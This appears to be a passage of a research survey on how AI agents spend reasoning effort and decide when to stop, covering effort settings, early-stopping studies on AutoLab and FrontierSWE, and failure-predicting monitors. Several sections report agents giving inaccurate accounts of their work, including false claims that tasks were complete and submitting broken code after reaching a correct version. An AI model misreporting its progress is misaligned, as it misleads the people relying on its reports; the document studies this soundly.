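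The experiments compared several forms of control on WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description. The agents used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Control during training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None (the best earlier training method) | 73.8% |
| Reward that favours short responses | 65.9% |
| Prior training on short reasoning | 71.3% |
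| Fixed cap on thinking | 79.2% |
| T2PO | 81.6% |

T2PO also needed about 25% fewer turns to complete a task during training. The reward for short responses did worse than no control, which suggests that length penalties may not carry over from maths to agents. The simple cap achieved most of T2PO's gain. With only the control within turns, the agent completed 63.7% of tasks, fewer than with no control. Cutting thinking short therefore seems to help only if something else stops the agent from repeating itself. The program decides when the thinking ends, as in the earlier work on best-of-N sampling, so this experiment provides little evidence about how agents respond to incentives.

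### Effort settings in commercial models

The companies that sell the leading models let customers adjust effort for each request.

| Company | Levels | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | High for most models, medium for Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 |
| OpenAI | Up to seven, from none to max, depending on the model | Depends on the model (medium for GPT-6.1 Sol) |
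| Google, for Gemini 3 models | minimal, low, medium, high | Depends on the model (medium for Gemini 3.8 Flash, high for 3.1 Pro) |

Google used to let customers set a token budget, up to 32,768 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but replaced it with levels, which it calls relative guidelines in *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*. According to Anthropic, the same level produces a different amount of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Sonnet 5. The default level also changed from high on Claude Opus 5 to medium on Opus 5.5.

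An effort level can affect whether the model thinks as well as how much. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that Claude almost always thinks at high effort but skips thinking on simple tasks at low effort. At lower levels, Claude also tends to combine several operations into one tool call. Some Claude models let the customer change the level partway through a conversation, for example to ask for more effort once a task turns out to be hard. On some models, OpenAI offers a "pro" mode that does more work at any given level, and OpenAI charges for the extra tokens.

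Raising the effort level has much the same effect as lowering g. With a penalty on all answers and the numbers used earlier, halving g adds 693 tokens on any question that was already worth attempting. For a question with a ceiling of 0.8, the first halving raises accuracy from 70% to 75% and the second only to 77.5%. According to Anthropic's advice for Claude Fable 5.2, which fits this pattern, high effort already gives most of the gain in capability, and the maximum level often adds only a little more than the one below it. On some tasks, the maximum level led an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, to overthink.

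Customers can also set a hard limit on tokens. A model that faces a length penalty can stop reasoning early enough to give an answer, but a hard limit may cut it off while it is still reasoning. OpenAI warns that a customer may then pay for the reasoning and get no visible answer, and recommends leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens at first.

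## How much effort AI agents spend before they stop

An effort setting or a token limit affects how much work an agent can do, but on long tasks the agent usually decides when to stop. Several benchmarks now grade an agent's work repeatedly during a run, so researchers can compare the result when it stops with what more work would have achieved. Agents often stop while they could still improve the result. They also keep working after solving a problem, and on attempts that are going to fail.

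### Early stops on long tasks

In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied two benchmarks that give an agent hours to improve a piece of work and count only its best submission. AutoLab has 36 research-engineering tasks with time budgets of 2 to 12 hours, and FrontierSWE has 34 software tasks with a limit of 20 hours. On AutoLab, 66% of runs ended because the agent stopped, after a median of 32% of the time budget. On FrontierSWE, 77% of runs ended before the limit, after a median of 53% of the allowed time.

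Neither benchmark penalizes time, so an agent optimizing only for its score would have no reason to stop early unless it had reached the maximum.

The table shows how much the AutoLab models differed. The last two columns give the points gained after the first 5% of the budget, divided by the time allowed in the first and by the time actually worked in the second.

| Model | Runs the agent ended | Median share of budget used | Gain per budget allowed | Gain per budget worked |
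|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 95% | 51.9 | 64.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 38% | 100% | 51.2 | 59.9 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 63% | 68% | 49.1 | 71.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 64% | 46.4 | 78.6 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 51% | 99% | 43.5 | 59.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 21% | 41.6 | 122.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 21% | 32.3 | 118.6 |

Gemini and GPT, the two models that stopped earliest, made the most progress per hour worked but the least per hour allowed. Part of their advantage per hour worked comes from stopping early, since every model progresses fastest at the start. But Gemini still ranked first and GPT third over an early period when most runs of every model were still going.

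Zheng and colleagues studied what triggers a stop by comparing runs of the same model on the same task at the same point in the budget. Agents tended to stop just after submitting work, whether or not it had raised their score. The last submission before a stop set a new best score only 26% of the time on AutoLab and 30% on FrontierSWE, compared with 47% and 44% for the other submissions in those runs. On AutoLab, agents claimed the work was complete in 87% of their stops. Only 3% of the final messages mentioned time, and agents checked the clock in 10% of runs.

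Zheng and colleagues then looked at runs that were within 5 points of a stopped run when it ended but kept going. By the deadline, these runs had gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE. The stopped agents might have gained less if they had continued, since an agent may stop because it has run out of ideas. Still, when the researchers also matched AutoLab runs on recent progress, the later gains were between 4.7 and 8.4 points.

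### When more time is worth its cost

An agent or its principal could decide whether to continue by looking at how long ago the last improvement came, or at how far the score is below what seems attainable. Zheng and colleagues call this second quantity headroom. They found that the two predict different things:

- The time since the last improvement helps predict when the next one will come. Each doubling of this time multiplied the odds of a new best in the next step by 0.92 on AutoLab, which might be noise, and by 0.74 on FrontierSWE.
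- Headroom predicts how large the next improvement will be. A run 10 points behind others of the same model made a jump that was 6.5 points larger on AutoLab and 8.7 points larger on FrontierSWE.

Their stopping model combines the two. Let π be the chance of an improvement in the next step, μ(g) its average size when headroom is g, and c the cost of a step. The next step is worth taking if

πμ(g) > c.

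Suppose an agent loses 0.5 points for each step and an improvement closes half the headroom on average. The chance of an improvement is 12% just after the last one and falls to 8% after a long wait. The table shows the expected gain from one more step.

| Headroom | Just after an improvement | After a long wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 30 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

With 30 points of headroom, the agent should continue even after a long wait. With 5 points, it should stop even right after an improvement, because headroom never grows and the chance of an improvement never exceeds 12%. The time since the last improvement can change the decision only when headroom is between 8.3 and 12.5. Zheng and colleagues prove a general version of this result. It resembles Pandora's rule, in which poor results from opened boxes don't change the reservation values of the boxes still closed.

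An agent that stops whenever it submits work will sometimes stop when the work could still improve a lot. A principal that ends every stalled run will also sometimes end one that could still improve a lot, since a run that is far behind may have the most to gain.

Zheng and colleagues estimated the attainable score on a task as the 75th percentile of other models' final scores. They tested a program that ended a run when the expected gain was too small for the time it would take, and started a new run if the agent quit before that point. The program used half of a task's budget on average and beat the best simpler rules by 5.9 points on AutoLab and 5.4 on FrontierSWE. The gain was less than half as large when the program used the time since the last improvement instead of headroom.

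### Restarting agents that quit

In a simpler remedy that needs no estimate of headroom, the principal starts a new run with the remaining time whenever the agent quits, then keeps the best submission from all the runs. This raised scores by 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE. The models that had left the most time unused gained the most.

Adding a rule to restart any run that went 20% of the budget without improvement lowered scores by 4.6 points on AutoLab and 11.5 on FrontierSWE. A new run has to repeat progress the old one had already made.

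These figures come from combining recorded runs, so they assume that an agent given less time would behave the same way, which is plausible because the agents rarely checked the clock. The recordings can't show whether telling the agent to continue would work better than starting again. A third benchmark, EdgeBench, doesn't let agents stop early. Of the gains its models made between hours 2 and 12, 31–43% came after hour 6, so agents can make useful progress late in a run if they have to keep working.

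### Working on after a correct answer

Coding agents often seem to keep working after they have fixed a software bug. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved an agent's code after every step and later ran each version against the benchmark's official tests to count how many steps the agent took after its code first became correct. In their main experiments, with Qwen3-Coder and Laguna-XS.2, a median of 35–60% of the steps in successful runs came after that point. The medians for Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna were 54% and 36%.

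Agents spent about half to two thirds of these extra steps on checks, such as running tests, and most of the rest on reading files and searching the code. In 1–8% of the runs that reached a correct version, the agent later broke it and submitted a wrong one.

The agents never saw the official tests, so unlike Cim and colleagues, they didn't know when their code was correct and further work was unnecessary. Qwen3-Coder solved 44% of the tasks on the Python benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Its first version was correct in 82% of the runs that ever reached a correct one, so it would have solved only about 36% of the tasks if it had always submitted its first version. By the same calculation, Laguna-XS.2 would have solved 25% instead of 48% of the tasks on a benchmark with nine programming languages. A perfect stopping rule would have raised its score from 48% to 52%.

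### Whether the agent can tell that it is done

Both findings can be true because the tasks differ in what counts as finished. A bug fix is scored only on whether it passes the official tests, so more work can't raise the score once it passes. An AutoLab task asks for the best result the agent can get, so a working submission may still leave a lot of room for improvement. In both cases, the agent has to judge when to stop. It can't see that its bug fix is already correct, and on an open-ended task it may stop as soon as it has a working submission.

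Agents also misjudge tasks with a definite end. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long patient-advocacy cases. Of 717 final summaries that clearly claimed the case was complete, 32% came from runs that hadn't achieved every required outcome. Most incomplete runs ended because the agent stopped, and in only 3% of those had the agent done no work. The paper's main explanation is that agents failed to find a route to the solution, which suggests that many of the false claims were mistakes.

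A principal can refuse to accept a stop without evidence. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) compared such a rule with an ordinary controller. In runs that started with the work incomplete, the agent stopped too early without support in 40 of 66 cases under the ordinary controller and in none under the stricter rule. Over all the runs, half of which started differently, supported completions rose only from 92 to 97 out of 132. The stricter rule checks the agent's claim, whereas the reward schemes that deter false progress reports make lying unprofitable.

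### Stopping runs that are going to fail

Agents are also slow to recognise failure. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, recorded five models working on box-pushing puzzles, web searches, software bugs and warehouse management. They then showed each model its own run up to a given turn and asked how much more of its budget it would need, or whether success was now impossible. Every model underestimated its needs more often than it overestimated them. In runs that failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

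Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if each run had ended the first time the model called success impossible.

| Model | Failed runs stopped | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 58% | 64% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 56% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 50% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 46% | 39% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 28% | 2.2% |

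The false alarm rate is the share of predictions made during successful runs that were false alarms. The rule would have lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

In the two-step task at the start, an agent whose effort was deducted from its reward gave up after bad news. These models kept working in many runs that they rated as hopeless when asked. They don't seem to have been saving effort, although they faced no penalty for using tokens as long as they stayed within the budget.

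Some agents also manage a known budget badly. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had to turn their own ability at a task into something that takes fewer resources to run, and 21 of 60 runs used up the budget before the agent submitted its work. Removing the cutoff helped some of them a lot. But 47 of the 60 results were still clearly worse than the model doing the task itself, down from 48, so the budget was rarely the main problem.

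A separate program can decide when to stop instead. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, trained small language models to predict failure from an agent's last three actions and their results. The agent itself doesn't change. The monitor checks the run every three steps and ends it if the predicted risk is too high. If r is the share of successes it wrongly stops, m its own cost and g the spending it avoids, both as a share of the original spending, the monitor lowers the cost per solved task when

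g > m + r.

On SWE-bench Verified, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, the monitor cost 1.5% of the original spending and stopped 1% of the runs that would have succeeded. To lower the cost per solved task, it had to avoid more than 2.5% of the original spending. It avoided about 7%, so the cost per solved task fell by 4.5%. When the large model GPT-5.6 Sol was the monitor, its checks cost $33.20, more than the $28.44 the agent cost.

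On a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, the cost per solved task fell by 24%, but the monitor also stopped 28% of the runs that would have succeeded. By these figures, the principal gains only if a solved task is worth less than about 1.6 times the average cost per solved task without the monitor. For many software bugs, a solution is probably worth far more than that.

Some signs of failure appear inside the model before they show in its behaviour. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of three small models while the models played a crafting game and shopped on a simulated website. In most cases the classifiers could usefully predict failure within the first rounds, while predictions from visible behaviour became useful only around the third or fourth. Stopping the runs that the classifiers predicted would fail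 saved, in the best case, 60% of tokens while keeping about 90% of successes. This doesn't show that the model itself could use the information, and the classifiers may partly be detecting hard tasks.

### Other explanations for early stopping

Stopping early doesn't by itself show that an agent is economising on effort. An economising agent should be more likely to stop when it has less to gain. On AutoLab and FrontierSWE, Zheng and colleagues found that the current score had no detectable effect on the chance of stopping once they allowed for the time since the last submission.

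Two more detailed results, however, weakly suggest that some agents settle for a result that seems good enough. On AutoLab, agents were 1.3 percentage points more likely to stop right after a submission when the score was 10 points higher. On FrontierSWE, agents were 7.2 percentage points more likely to stop in the next step after passing the median final score of other models.

A habit learned in training is a more direct explanation for why agents tend to stop after they submit. If training trajectories usually end with a submission, a model may learn to end its run after submitting, even if work remains. In about 11% of the AutoLab stops, the agent announced its next step and then ended its turn, wrote a tool call as ordinary text, or waited for approval from a user who wasn't there, so it stopped without deciding to finish. Habits from conversations with users could produce all three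 behaviors.

Other stops probably happened because agents wrongly thought they were finished. In 26% of the AutoLab stops, the agent claimed to have reached an optimum, a theoretical limit or diminishing returns. Another run of the same model later overtook 24% of these runs, compared with 46% of runs in which the agent made other claims of completion. The agents' judgement was therefore somewhat informative, but often wrong.

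Agents may also stop because a long record of earlier work fills the model's context or makes it harder to use. When Zheng and colleagues controlled for context length and recent tool calls on AutoLab, agents were still more likely to stop soon after an improvement. Context length therefore doesn't explain this pattern, although it may still make agents stop sooner overall.

An agent can also save effort out of habit. For example, a model trained with a length penalty may keep stopping early in a task that has no such penalty and gives it no reason to save effort.

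### Whether rewards change what agents do

A more direct test is to change the reward and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen point to growing evidence that AI agents can understand and react to economic incentives. The clearest evidence so far comes from tests that state the rewards and costs in a prompt.

Malenfant also ran a version of the experiment described earlier in which the partner did not follow a script. Both agents chose freely whether to answer the local question or give up k in reward to uncover the other's hazard. If both uncovered the hazards and chose correctly, each got 0.65 − k. If neither did, each got 0.35 from the local question, so uncovering the hazards was better for the pair when k was below 0.30. But an agent whose partner was uncovering its hazard could get 0.50 by answering its local question, so a selfish agent would uncover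 its partner's hazard only if k was below 0.15.

GPT-5.6 Sol uncovered the hazard 99% of the time when the cost k was 0.15, 70% when it was 0.30 and 4% when it was 0.40. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 100% at no cost to 46% at 0.30 and 13% at 0.40. Both models switched near the point where cooperation no longer benefited the pair. Claude Fable 5 fell from 56% at no cost to 6% at 0.15, but with a scripted partner it nearly always uncovered the hazard, even at a loss, so a model's response to the same kind of cost can depend heavily on the setting.

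Malenfant measured the choices and derived the switching points from the payoffs. The penalty was a deduction of points, so the experiment shows how models respond to a stated penalty but not whether they try to save their own computation.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* combines a simulation with a smaller experiment on real models. In the simulation, a scheme that rewarded verified work and gave important tasks more resources raised the value produced per unit of cost from 7.1 to 16.7 and reduced the share of success claims that were false from 33% to 12%. The simulated agents followed a formula in which reward increased effort, so these results follow from the simulation's assumptions and aren't evidence about language models. Even in the simulation, removing the reward for staying in the job changed the return by only 0.1%.

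The real experiment had 240 runs on 60 office-style tasks, such as scheduling meetings. Telling the model that its bonus and continued employment depended on success had no detectable effect. The success rate was 87% with the message and 90% without it. When the researcher instead sent the more valuable tasks to a stronger model with a larger thinking budget, and allowed a retry after any failure, success rose to 100%. That increase shows the value of extra resources, but it isn't evidence that a reward made a model work harder.

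The message about the bonus was also unlikely to make a difference, because the models already solved every task in three of the four categories. Nothing the models received depended on their success.

*Artificial Effort* (2026) likewise found no significant effect from promising models $0.50 for each correct answer. It argues that a language model has no effort to adjust, because each query triggers a fixed computation. This reasonably describes a model that writes a short answer of fixed length, but the runs on AutoLab and FrontierSWE show that it doesn't fit models that decide how long to reason, how many tools to call and when to submit.

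None of these experiments changed the value of further progress on a long task and then measured when the agent stopped. An agent that economises on effort should work longer when improvements are worth more or tokens cost less, while one that stops out of habit should stop at about the same point regardless.
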